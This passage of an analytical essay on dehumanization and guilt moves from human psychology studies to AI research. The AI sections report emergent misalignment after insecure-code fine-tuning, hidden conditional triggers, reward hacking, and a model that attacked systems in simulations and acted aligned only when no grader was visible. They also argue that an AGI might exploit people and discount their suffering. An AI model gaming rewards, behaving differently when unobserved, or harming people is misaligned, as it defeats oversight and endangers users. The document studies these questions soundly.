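Other critics note that many perpetrators enjoyed degrading their victims, which suggests they knew the victims could feel humiliation. This is a particular problem for the claim that killers deny their victims' capacity to feel. The objection is weaker for killers who took no pleasure in the work, such as the men who were sickened by the shootings.

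Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), psychologists who helped develop the concept of dehumanization, replied to Over in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*. They call the view she criticizes an "unrecognizable straw man" and accuse her of ignoring much of the evidence. They think dehumanization comes in degrees, so someone can see a group as human but somewhat lacking in human qualities. If they are right, someone can call Jews both parasites and thieves without contradiction.

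Giner-Sorolla, whose experiments with Castano started much of the research on harm and infrahumanization, makes a similar argument. In *Commentary on Over (2021)*, Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021) welcome Over's suggestions for future work but argue that most of her challenges attack an exaggerated version of what researchers claim. They treat humanity as a category built around a typical example. People agree that a penguin is a bird but consider it a worse example than a robin, and they may similarly see some groups as poorer examples of humanity.

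Philosophy Talk's *Human, Subhuman, or Both?* argues that dehumanizers think of their victims as both human and subhuman, and that this contradiction is irrational but essential to how dehumanization works. One of its examples is Donald Trump's remark about MS-13 gang members, in which he said how bad "these people" were and then said they weren't people but animals.

In *Falsifying the dehumanisation hypothesis*, Over replies that her critics disagree with one another about what dehumanization is. This is a reasonable complaint, because it is hard to imagine what a killer could say that would count against the theory if dehumanization can mean seeing victims as vermin, as slightly less human, or as human and subhuman at once. Asking separately about experience, agency and character avoids much of this problem.

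Over's arguments are mainly about whether dehumanization causes violence, and they are weaker against the idea that people use it to excuse violence afterwards. People don't feel guilty about killing lice, so a man who really saw his victims as lice would have nothing to rationalize. If he keeps insisting that they were vermin, he probably partly knows that they weren't. Excuses also don't have to be consistent, so someone troubled by what he has done can call the dead vermin one day and traitors the next, if each makes him feel a little better.

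But her examples suggest that blame is at least as important an excuse as mind denial when people kill those they consider enemies or criminals. The executioners said that murderers had forfeited their right to live, and Nazi writers accused Jews of plotting against Germany. Both excuses require a victim who can plan and choose, as do the imagined punishments that Rai and colleagues studied. A killer looking for an excuse may therefore exaggerate his victims' capacity to think.

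## When harm makes people see more mind in the victim

Harm can also make people see the victim as more able to feel. In some experiments, people who only read about the harm reacted this way, even when the victim was a machine or a dead body.

Adrian Ward, Andrew Olsen and Daniel Wegner reported these experiments in *The Harm-Made Mind* (2013). In the first, participants read about Ann, a patient in a permanent vegetative state who could not feel pain and had no prospect of recovery. Live Science's *Don't Hurt That Robot! How Morality Muddles Perception of a Mind* describes the two versions of her story. In one, a nurse looked after Ann properly. In the other, the nurse unplugged Ann's food supply every night, hoping to starve her and collect money promised by a relative. Participants who read the second version thought Ann was more aware and more capable of acting and feeling pain.

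Participants also saw more mind in a corpse after reading that a mortician had violated it, and in a social robot called George after reading that its caretaker regularly stabbed its sensors with a scalpel. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm*, participants credited these victims with emotions, hunger, self-control and planning as well as pain.

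The explanation comes from moral typecasting theory. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) argue that people understand every wrong as involving two minds, one that intends the act and one that suffers from it. A nurse who starves Ann for money is plainly doing wrong, so readers feel that someone must be suffering, and Ann is the only candidate. Psychologists call this dyadic completion. Ward and his colleagues consider it a mistake, since the nurse's cruelty isn't evidence of what Ann can feel.

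Their fifth experiment had the opposite result. Participants read about Sharon, a healthy, conscious woman whose boss either physically abused her or behaved normally. Those who read about the abuse thought she was less able to feel pain. Ward and his colleagues concluded that harm makes people see more mind in victims who seem to have little, and less in victims who have a full mind.

### Later tests with robots

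Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, repeated the robot story with 429 people, and then a slightly reworded version with 677. In the harmless version, the caretaker oiled the robot's circuits. Ward's story had mentioned that George could detect and show emotions, which might have made the effect larger, so Wieringa and colleagues also wrote a version in which it could not. These were the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7:

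| Experiment and robot | Pain, stabbed | Pain, oiled | Mind overall, stabbed | Mind overall, oiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, shows emotions | 2.95 | 2.61 | 3.76 | 3.82 |
| First, shows none | 2.09 | 1.84 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| Second, shows emotions | 2.73 | 2.14 | 3.39 | 3.58 |
| Second, shows none | 1.57 | 1.34 | 2.17 | 2.00 |

Reading about the stabbing made people slightly more willing to believe that the robot could feel pain. But all the pain ratings were below the midpoint of the scale, so most people still doubted it. The stabbing had no overall effect on how much mind people saw in the robot, and its effect on pain ratings was much smaller than in the original experiment.

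Wieringa and colleagues found that, among participants who gave the same pain rating, those who had read about the stabbing saw less mind in the robot than those who had read about the oiling. They suggest that these participants may have dehumanized the robot to justify the harm. But participants had done nothing that needed justifying, and the statistical method could produce this result by itself. If the stabbing raised pain ratings and changed nothing else, someone who gave a 3 after reading about it would have given a lower rating after reading about the oiling. That person is probably more sceptical about robots than someone who gave a 3 after the oiling, so comparing the two would make harm appear to lower perceived mind when it had not.

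Dennis Küster and Aleksandra Swiderska used pictures instead of stories. In 2018 they found that people saw more mind in injured faces, including faces altered to look robotic. In *Seeing the mind of robots* (2020), they showed each of 253 people one computer-generated figure, either human or robotic. Some figures had a burn on the face. In each picture, a hand pointed a taser at the figure or held out a flower.

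People saw more mind in the burned figures (p = .01). For the human figure, a burn raised the average rating from 4.19 to 4.42 when the hand held a taser, and from 4.05 to 5.37 when it held a flower. For the robot, the rating rose from 2.00 to 2.28 with the taser and from 2.26 to 2.42 with the flower. Whether the hand held a taser or a flower made no reliable difference (p = .113).

That last result is consistent with typecasting theory, because a kind act also needs a recipient. But the burn itself raised the ratings, and the picture didn't show who had caused it. Perhaps seeing an injury makes people think about pain, without needing to infer a missing victim. Being hurt also led people to see more mind in the human figure but less in Sharon.

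The theory has been worse at predicting how people see those who do harm. It implies that people should credit a wrongdoer with more capacity to plan and act, but Atlas of Science's *People and companies who do harm are dehumanized, not typecasted* (2015) summarizes several studies in which people saw harmful individuals and companies as less rational and less self-controlled. *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents* (2020), also by Swiderska and Küster, reports that people dehumanize robots that do harm, too.

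### Whether having no stake in the harm explains the difference

In most of these experiments, unlike those that found mind denial, the participants had neither caused the harm nor gained from it. People with nothing to excuse have no reason to play down a victim's pain. The roast beef experiment fits this explanation, because students who expected to eat apples hardly changed their view of the animal. So does the experiment in which people imagined pricking a stranger for $10 and then saw less mind in him.

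Having a stake in the harm does not fully explain when people see less mind in the victim. Participants thought Sharon was less able to feel pain, although they had no part in her abuse and gained nothing from it. Americans who read about villagers eating tree kangaroos had no stake in the animal's death, but they also thought it would suffer less. Having a stake doesn't reliably lower ratings either. In the York studies of Lagos and the garment factories, British participants credited the victims with more negative emotion even when they had read that people in Britain were partly to blame.

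Ward's proposal that the victim's starting level of mind decides the direction explains the result for Sharon. It also fits the study by Rai and colleagues, in which people who imagined pricking a sleeping stranger for money did not see less mind in him. But it doesn't easily explain why students waiting for roast beef lowered their rating of the cow's mind from near the middle of the scale, while a burn raised the ratings of Küster and Swiderska's human figures, which started at almost the same level. The questions differed between the studies, so the ratings aren't strictly comparable, but it seems unlikely that a single threshold separates victims who gain perceived mind from those who lose it.

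Whether the injury is visible doesn't explain the difference either. A burned face raised ratings of the victim's mind, but a picture of an animal being slaughtered lowered them among meat eaters. This contrast fits the idea that having a stake in the harm matters, since the meat eaters had one and the people looking at the burned figures did not.

A direct test of the idea would need to compare people who do something to a victim with people who watch someone else do it. *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it* (Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa, 2017) made this comparison for helping. Its 129 Japanese participants read about a broken household robot that either they or a relative repaired or, in the control versions, only moved to the next room. People who imagined repairing the robot thought it more capable of pleasure than people who imagined moving it (p = .004). When the relative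 did the work, repairing the robot made no significant difference (p = .872).

So it can matter whether people act or only watch, although the effect was weaker for the robot's capacity to feel in general (p = .087). The observers' results don't fit well with typecasting theory, which predicts that watching a good deed should also make people see a mind in its recipient. Comparing people who do harm with people who watch it would be more useful here. If people saw more pain in a robot when a stranger stabbed it, but less when they stabbed it themselves for money, the likely reason would be their stake in the harm. On present evidence, such a stake is probably one influence among several, because it is neither necessary nor sufficient for people to deny a victim's mind.

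### Feeling less human after hurting someone

Some people who harm others come to see themselves, rather than the victim, as less human. Brock Bastian and colleagues asked 53 students to recall either rejecting someone or having an everyday conversation. The students rated how human they had felt, on items such as being warm and open-minded or being cold "like a robot". Those who recalled a rejection averaged 3.70 out of 7, and the others averaged 4.85.

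In a second experiment, pairs of students tossed a ball to each other for three minutes while either including or ignoring a third person, who was working with the researchers. Those who ignored the third person rated their own humanity at 3.56, compared with 5.50 for those who included them. The gap remained after the researchers took mood and self-esteem into account. But it may be less dramatic than it looks, because students who had just ignored someone on instruction had behaved coldly and were accurate in saying so.

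Maryam Kouchaki and three colleagues measured something closer to mind denial in *The Link Between Self-Dehumanization and Immoral Behavior* (2018). They asked people to rate their own capacity for things like feeling emotion and acting on purpose. People who imagined cheating on an exam rated themselves 5.83 out of 7, while those who imagined failing it honestly gave 6.21, so the lower rating seems to come from doing wrong and not just from having a bad experience. Kyle Dobson, one of the researchers, said in the Association for Psychological Science's *How Self-Dehumanization Spirals Into Unethical Behavior* that people who deny their own ability to plan and control themselves may feel less responsible for what they did. On this view, wrongdoers can excuse themselves by denying their own agency, without denying the victim's mind.

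The two teams disagree about what happens next. Bastian and colleagues think people who feel less human try to make up for it by doing good. Students who had given someone the silent treatment offered more unpaid help to another researcher than students who had talked normally. They averaged 0.71 against 0.19 on a scale where each point was 15 minutes. Students who felt less human also offered more. But only 33 students took part, and the researcher they offered to help was not the person they had ignored.

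Kouchaki and colleagues think that feeling less human leads to more wrongdoing. In one of their experiments, one group wrote about a time when they had not felt fully capable as a human being, and another wrote about their morning routine. In a paid word puzzle afterwards, 46.6 percent of the first group claimed to have solved an unsolvable item, compared with 28.6 percent of the second.

In their final experiment, they tried to show the whole spiral with 429 students. A computer mistakenly told 293 of them that they had won $2, and 134 kept the money without reporting the error. Those 134 later cheated more on a word puzzle than students who had won fairly, claiming an average of 0.94 impossible answers compared with 0.65. This is weak evidence for a spiral, since students willing to cheat once are probably willing to cheat twice. Students were randomly assigned to be tempted or not, so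 the fair comparison is between everyone in those two groups, and both averaged 0.65.

The teams may also have studied different situations. Ignoring someone has an obvious victim, and the students had no selfish reason to do it, while keeping $2 means giving in to temptation with no obvious victim. Kouchaki and colleagues suggest this may explain the disagreement. Their suggestion is reasonable, because someone who has hurt a particular person can try to make amends, whereas someone who cheated a computer may just conclude that they have no self-control. No experiment has varied only the presence of a victim and then offered people both a chance to help and a chance to cheat.

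### Apologizing, paying and denying responsibility

Vaes (2021), in *Tethered humanity*, studied how apologizing affects the way harm-doers see themselves and their victims. Students in Australia chatted online with a supposed fellow participant. The experimenter persuaded some of them to be rude, for instance by calling the other person's course boring, but stressed that it was their choice. The rude students rated themselves and the other person on human traits such as warmth, maturity and self-control, and then apologized. The other person accepted or refused the apology, as instructed. All the students then repeated the ratings.

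Being rude lowered students' ratings of their own humanity more clearly than their ratings of the victim's, and they still saw the victim as more human than themselves. Both ratings rose when the victim accepted the apology. When the victim refused, the victim's rating fell and the students' self-ratings recovered only slightly (p = .08).

Vaes takes this to mean that harm-doers need to restore the victim's humanity to recover their own. But the students may simply have liked the victim less after the refusal, because a person who won't forgive a mild insult seems less warm and open, and both traits were on the list. The group whose apology was refused had only 20 students. Because the experimenter told all the rude students to apologize, the study can't show who would have done so unprompted.

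In another of his studies, 169 Italians thought about someone they were in conflict with. Those who first imagined acting aggressively towards this person rated themselves as less human, but later rated both themselves and the other person as more human, even when they had no chance to imagine helping. Those who hadn't imagined aggression didn't change their ratings. So a guilty harm-doer may come to see more humanity in the victim, the reverse of mind denial, though imagining a hostile act has few consequences.

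Evidence on when people prefer one outlet to another is scattered. The experiments with trading stamps and with insults that could be taken back suggest that people turn to excuses more when they can't repair the damage. To deny responsibility, people need someone or something else to blame, as executioners can blame their orders. Denying responsibility may also work only briefly, since uneasy meat eaters didn't repeat this excuse when their unease returned.

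In nearly all of this research, the experimenter decided which outlet for guilt people had. When people have several, using the first may relieve the guilt that would have led them to use the next, so the order in which researchers offer them could determine the result. The finding on refused apologies at least suggests looking for mind denial among people who have tried to make amends and failed, or whose victims are dead and can't forgive them.

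## Language models that change their views after acting

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting the next word in vast amounts of mostly human-written text. Developers then train them further to behave like helpful assistants. A model normally starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so researchers can run the same experiment hundreds of times on effectively the same participant. Psychologists have used this to test whether a model's stated opinions shift to match something it has just written. Other researchers have trained models to do something harmful and examined how their answers on unrelated subjects changed.

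### Essays about Putin

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the essay task that dissonance researchers use with students. In the first study, the model wrote 150 essays in separate conversations, with 50 in favour of the Russian president Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 about a topic in statistics. The researchers told it that it could choose a side, but that one kind of essay would be more useful to them. They then announced an unrelated task, told it not to base its answers on the essay, and asked it to rate Putin's leadership, impact on Russia, economic effectiveness and vision, each on a seven-point scale.

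The ratings still shifted in the direction of the essays. Compared with the statistics group, they were 2.16 standard deviations higher after a favourable essay and 1.80 lower after a critical one. Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* reports that Putin's leadership scored 1.5 scale points higher after a favourable essay than after a critical one, and his impact on Russia two points higher.

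Lehr and colleagues point out that these effects are far larger than those in research on people, but the comparison is unfair because an effect size in standard deviations depends on how much ratings vary within each group. Fifty conversations with one model are more like asking one student fifty times than asking fifty students with different politics and upbringings, so the ratings vary less and the same shift produces a bigger effect size. Still, two points out of seven is a large shift after a single essay.

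The second study, with 900 conversations, varied choice. Half the time the researchers offered the model a choice as before, and half the time they simply told it which essay to write. These were its average ratings of Putin, in standard deviations from the overall mean:

| Essay | No choice | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.846 | 1.241 |
| Statistics | −0.100 | 0.005 |
| Against Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 |

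Compared with the statistics essay, a favourable essay raised the rating by 0.95 without a choice and by 1.24 with one. A critical essay lowered it by 0.81 without a choice and by 1.09 with one. Choice made the shift about a third larger in both directions, and both increases were statistically significant. But the shift without a choice was still roughly three-quarters as large as the shift with one, whereas dissonance theory predicts little change in people who act under orders.

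The effect of choice barely changed when the researchers accounted for the quality and positivity of all 600 essays about Putin, as scored by another model, Claude 3.5. They checked this because the model might have written better essays when it had a choice, and its own arguments might then have influenced the ratings more. The result also held for essays about the presidents of China and Egypt, according to Harvard.

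A harder problem is that the two sets of instructions differed in more than whether they offered a choice. One was a polite request which explained that the researchers already had plenty of essays on the other side, while the other was an order. Any of these differences in wording could have affected the ratings.

### Whether it matters who wrote the essay

A model's context window is all the text it can use to produce the next word, including the user's messages and its own earlier replies. If that text is full of praise for Putin, the model is more likely to produce more praise. Lehr and colleagues accepted that this could explain the results of their first study, but argued that it couldn't explain why choice mattered.

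In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) repeated the first study three times. In some conversations GPT-4o wrote the essay, and in others the user supplied one. The ratings moved towards the essay in both cases. If GPT-4o had been adjusting its opinion to fit its own behavior, an essay by someone else should not have had this effect.

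Cummins and colleagues also objected to treating the context window as a rival explanation. They argued that everything a model produces depends on the text in its context window, and that small changes in wording or formatting often alter its answers in surprising ways. On this view, the effect of choice is just another example of that sensitivity.

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al*, replied that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, not that it is sentient. They also presented new data that they say invalidate their critics' evidence. The critics repeated only the first study, so they never varied choice. Their experiments explain why the model's ratings follow the essay, but not why the ratings follow it further when the model supposedly chose to write it.

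The effect of choice has a simple explanation that doesn't require the model to have a self. People who volunteer to praise a politician usually like him, while people who praise him under orders may not. A program that has learned to continue human writing plausibly should therefore produce a warmer rating after a voluntary essay than after a compulsory one. Lehr told Harvard's reporter that dissonance isn't known to be embedded in language the way biases about social groups are, but this explanation only requires language to reflect that freely expressed opinions tend to be sincere.

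GPT-4o's training data probably also included descriptions of dissonance experiments, and Lehr and colleagues used the standard instructions from those experiments. This might be why GPT-4o showed the textbook effect of free choice when students in 39 laboratories did not.

### Newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is far behind current models. Lehr said in *ChatGPT mimics human cognitive dissonance in psychological experiments, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) that he didn't know whether other models would show the effect or what mechanism produced it.

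*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) suggests that language models don't automatically change their views after acting. In this project, a language model played simulated people in classic experiments, including Festinger and Carlsmith's boring task. The researchers built theories of attitude change into some of these characters. A minimal character without them did not change its attitude in any condition. Playing a character in a simulation is different from answering as a chatbot, though, so this isn't a failed replication of the Putin study.

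In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used newer models to study a related question, whether harmful text affects later answers more when a model treats it as behavior to continue. They showed models eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, either as an assistant's replies to users or as documents to consult. They then asked 64 other questions, on subjects such as philosophy and wishes, and counted misaligned answers, those that conflict with how developers want an assistant to behave, such as dangerous advice or hostility towards people.

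Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers about 30 percentage points more often when the advice appeared as an assistant's replies than when it appeared in documents, where fewer than 1 percent of answers were misaligned. The gap was smaller for Grok 4.1, at 11 points for the financial advice, and several other leading recent models showed no gap.

Past conduct alone had little effect on Gemini. When the researchers presented the financial advice as a log of an assistant's past answers, without asking the model to continue in the same way, 3.9 percent of its answers were misaligned. Adding an instruction to keep the same style and attitude raised this to 52.3 percent. With documents presented as someone else's work, the same instruction raised the figure from zero to 68 percent. This looks more like imitation than an attempt to justify earlier behavior. Grok, however, mostly did not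 continue harmful text that came from an outside tool, so the source of the text can matter for some models.

### Training on insecure code

Research on fine-tuning offers a closer parallel than the essays about Putin, which don't harm anyone directly. In fine-tuning, developers adjust a finished model by training it on a small set of extra examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples in which an assistant answers programming requests with insecure code, which would let hackers into the user's software. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the assistant did not warn them.

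Afterwards, when asked questions unrelated to programming, the models sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or said that AIs should enslave humans. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to general misbehavior "emergent misalignment". According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was strongest in GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned in the original tests.

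Several of the same researchers later found that this control could also produce misaligned answers. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the examples with a legitimate purpose. It gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when the questions came with a note about preparing class materials "for legitimate purposes only", 7.1 percent of its answers were misaligned. One of them was that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with the same note, so the note alone was not responsible. With the note, GPT-4o's rate was only 0.3 percent.

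The researchers found the same pattern when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When a fifth of the training examples were insecure code, GPT-4.1 seemed well behaved under normal testing, but 31.2 percent of its answers were misaligned when it was instructed to format them like code. In another experiment, a fifth of the examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but never when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip.

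### Permission to cheat

Training on ready-made examples of insecure code makes a model more likely to produce text that someone else has prepared, but the model never chooses to do anything. Reinforcement learning is closer to acting, because the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Sometimes the model earns the reward by cheating, which is called reward hacking. For instance, it may find a way to pass the tests for a program without writing one that works.

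In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported that a model which had learned to cheat in this way also became misaligned in other ways. When they told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, the misalignment spread much less. Anthropic has used this technique, called inoculation prompting, in training its own models.

Inoculation also has limits. In one test, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with instructions that asked for wrong answers. When they repeated those instructions and asked about other subjects, 11.6 to 21.6 percent of answers were misaligned, depending on which model had written the training answers. Researchers at Anthropic also found that predicting which instructions will work can be difficult, and that longer training sometimes weakens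 the effect.

In a follow-up from Anthropic, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) examined what happens without such precautions. They trained a large model on many tasks where the researchers knew it could cheat. The model then did serious harm in simulations where this could earn it a higher score, including attacking other people's computer systems. It appeared aligned when there was no obvious grader to satisfy.

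### An excuse or a character

These results look a little like rationalization, as if a model that has produced insecure code comes to express views that make harming users seem acceptable. Another possible explanation is that training on insecure code changes which character the model plays. The text it learned from contains many kinds of people, and those who secretly sabotage a customer's software are rarely kind and honest in other respects.

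Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue for the second reading in *The Persona Selection Model*. They think that a model learns to simulate many characters from its original training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each new training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. If the Assistant inserts security holes without being asked, it may be malicious, but if a teacher requested them, it is merely following instructions. This resembles self-perception theory, in which people infer their own attitudes from what they do.

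The control experiment with a legitimate purpose doesn't distinguish between the two readings, although people often cite it as evidence for the second. A teacher's request is also a good excuse, like the $20 in Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment, so dissonance theory predicts the same result.

Training GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the inoculation instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" reduces misalignment in ordinary tests. Calling the assistant evil doesn't excuse the code, so it should not relieve any pressure to justify it. But it does explain the code. If the assistant wrote it because the instruction called for an evil character, the code implies little about how the assistant behaves without that instruction.

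The content of the misaligned answers also favours the second reading. People make excuses to look better, so we would expect a model excusing itself to play down the danger of insecure code or blame careless users. Answers that praise Nazis make the model look far worse. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) also mentions earlier research that found a correlation between how harmfully these models behave and how they assess themselves. Successful excuses should weaken that correlation, because they let someone behave badly and keep a good opinion of themselves.

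Training can also change a model's apparent character when the behaviour it learns is harmless. Models trained to use archaic names for birds have gone on to answer as if they lived in the nineteenth century, for example by stating that the United States has 38 states. In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. An answer like that needs no excuse, but the 90 together suggest a character. The questions about Hitler's biography all asked for answers in an unusual format. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment and used that format to ask the model its name, it identified itself as Hitler 31 percent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to other questions.

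In the trivia experiment, GPT-4.1 became less misaligned when trained on wrong answers it had written itself (11.6 percent) than on wrong answers from another model (21.6 percent). Rationalization would predict the opposite, because excuses should matter most for one's own actions. One reason for the result may be that a model is already likely to produce text like its own, so training on that text changes it less. A similar experiment with Qwen3-32B found no benefit from using the model's own answers.

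Some researchers have looked for these characters inside the models by breaking a model's internal activity into "features", patterns that often correspond to a recognizable idea. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang et al. (2026) found that a feature for a toxic character had the strongest control over emergent misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) strengthened or weakened single features in four open models. This made normal models give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time and returned misaligned models almost to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found many stories about villains and domination.

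This is the best evidence for the second reading because it involves changing the proposed cause and observing the effect. However, not everyone finds the internal evidence convincing. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is brittle and depends on minor properties of the training examples. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but mostly because the good and bad examples differed in length. Wang et al.'s report that a few hundred harmless examples restore good behavior now needs checking for the same problem.

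The model that Qi, Wright and colleagues trained to cheat does not fit a simple version of the second reading well, since a thoroughly bad character should behave badly whether or not anyone is grading it. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn different characters for different situations, which would also fit the fishing trip. Their suggestion explains another result less well. Models trained on Hitler's biography with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character sometimes claimed to be Hitler when told never to adopt one. They may have been responding more to the familiar words than to the instruction's meaning. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely their own account explains the behavior of AI assistants.

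### Answers about victims

None of these experiments measured mind denial. Lehr and colleagues asked about Putin's record as a leader, and an essay criticizing him would do him little harm. In the research on insecure code, the victims would be the users whose software hackers could break into, but the researchers did not ask the models how much those users would suffer. The claim that AIs should enslave humans is hostile, but it doesn't imply that humans can't feel.

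Researchers could easily train one model to cheat users, train another on the same behavior with the users' consent, and ask both how much people like those users can feel. But a lower rating from the first model wouldn't necessarily mean that it was rationalizing the harm. Villains in its training text often call their victims vermin or say that they hardly matter, so a model that had taken on such a character might just be imitating them when it denies people's feelings.

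## Whether an AGI that exploits people would come to think less of them

Unlike a language model imitating villains, an AI with something like sympathy could have a motive of its own for thinking less of people, because it would then find hurting them less unpleasant. Applied to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn to do practically anything a capable person can, the argument has five premises:

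1. An AGI has social drives like those of humans, including sympathy.
2. It starts using people in ways that hurt them, because this serves some other goal.
3. Its sympathy makes hurting them unpleasant.
4. The cheapest way for it to feel better is to revise its view of people, so that their suffering seems less real or less important.
5. The revised view removes a restraint, and the AGI goes on to treat people worse.

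No single source makes this whole argument, but most of the parts come from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at Astera. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he considers giving an AGI such drives and warns that an AI that cares only about some future outcome will tend to pursue it ruthlessly. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he explains why sympathy makes other people's suffering unpleasant, which gives people a motive to stop sympathizing. The last premise draws on both his worry that an AGI could be as indifferent to humans as humans are to bacteria and Bandura's description of how people gradually move from mild harm to worse.

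### Sympathy as a reward signal

Byrnes studies brain-like AGI, a hypothetical AI whose learning and motivation would work much like those of the human brain. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) divides the brain into two systems. One, which includes the cortex, learns throughout life. The other, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives, such as the drives to avoid pain and to eat when hungry. These drives act as a reward function, which scores what happens so that the learning system can learn how to get higher scores. In a brain-like AGI, programmers would write the reward function.

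On this account, the brain corrects its beliefs when it predicts its sensory input wrongly, and its desires when it receives a reward or a punishment. As Byrnes explains in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), someone who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda gains a belief but no new desire, while someone who tries a new activity and enjoys it will want to do it again.

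In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes claims that when a language model writes something, it is nearly always because a person would write it in similar circumstances. A brain-like AGI would write it as part of a plan that it wants to carry out because of its past and present rewards. So if a brain-like AGI played down people's suffering, imitation would be a much less likely explanation than it is for current language models.

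Byrnes uses "Sympathy Reward" for the pleasure people feel when their friends or people they admire seem happy, and the displeasure they feel when those people seem to suffer. A thought alone can trigger this brain signal, such as the thought of a friend who is ill in another country. Byrnes illustrates why brains might work this way with fear of spiders. If people felt afraid only while they could see the spider, they could feel better by closing their eyes.

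Byrnes also imagines a supernatural being who offers him a button that would destroy a distant planet of billions of happy aliens and get his spouse a small bubble tea. Nobody would ever find out. He would refuse, because thinking about the aliens would feel as bad as stubbing his toe. An AGI whose reward depended only on its visible behavior would have no such reason to refuse, which is why Byrnes thinks the reward should depend partly on what the AGI is thinking. But a restraint that depends on how the AGI thinks about its victims can also fail if the AGI starts to think about them differently.

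This is a theory about brains, and much of it is hard to test. Byrnes calls the circuit behind sympathy hypothetical. When a reader complained that he seemed to add new parts to the theory as he went along, he replied that he knew the risk of making up explanations after the fact. He also doubted that psychology experiments could settle the matter, since he could explain almost any result.

### Five ways to stop feeling sympathy

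Byrnes lists five ways in which sympathy can fail to respond to someone who is suffering. They match the excuses available to Ruth, the invented manager whose pay cut cost Tomas his flat:

| What switches sympathy off or weakens it | What Ruth might do |
|---|---|
| Not thinking about the person | Avoid the building at night |
| Not seeing them as a person with feelings | Think of Tomas as part of the cleaning equipment |
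| Seeing them as an enemy | Decide that he was stealing from the company |
| Seeing them as unimportant | Remind herself that he is only a cleaner |
| Believing that they are fine | Assume that he has found another flat |

Other people's suffering feels bad, so people have a motive to do any of these things, and Byrnes thinks they do all of them. Only the second clearly involves mind denial. The simplest is to look away and think about something else, which doesn't require any opinion about the victim. An AGI that wanted relief might likewise just pay less attention to people, so the argument's fourth premise is too narrow.

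Byrnes finds it more puzzling that anyone keeps paying attention to a suffering friend. He suggests that anxiety can hold people's attention against their will, and that love or a general interest in other people may help. He also thinks people enjoy seeing themselves as compassionate, which he traces to a second drive, "Approval Reward". This drive makes people want those they like or admire to think well of them, and to credit them for helping rather than blame them for harming.

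Sympathy Reward responds to suffering no matter who caused it. It therefore explains the behavior of Lerner's onlookers, who disparaged a woman they had not hurt, at least as well as that of people who feel guilty. If Byrnes is right, an AGI could come to think less of suffering people it had merely failed to help. Ordinary guilt would depend more on Approval Reward.

### A toy example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AGI gains 5 points from exploiting a group of people and loses 8b points because of its sympathy for them, where b is its belief that they feel, from 0 (certain they don't) to 1 (certain they do). Its total is then 5 − 8b. When b is 1, the total is −3, so it would rather leave them alone. Exploiting them becomes worthwhile if b falls below 0.625. At 0.3, for example, the total is +2.6.

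Changing the size of the gain or the strength of the sympathy gives these totals:

| Gain | Strength of sympathy | Total at full belief | Total at a belief of 0.3 | Benefit of denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 | −3 | 2.6 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 20 | −15 | −1 | 14 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 7.6 | 5.6 |

An AGI without sympathy gains nothing from denial. One with strong sympathy would gain the most from denial if it had to exploit people, but it is also the least likely to exploit them, because even at a belief of 0.3 it would rather stop.

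The argument also has a gap. In the example, an AGI that fully believes its victims can feel would end up with −3, so it has no reason to start exploiting them unless something else changes, such as the size of the gain. With a gain of 10, it would exploit people despite the discomfort, and lowering its belief would then make it feel better without affecting that decision. But the lower belief would also apply to the next opportunity, and the AGI would now exploit people for a gain of only 5, which it would have refused at full belief. An excuse for one harm could therefore remove the restraint on another, as in Bandura's slide.

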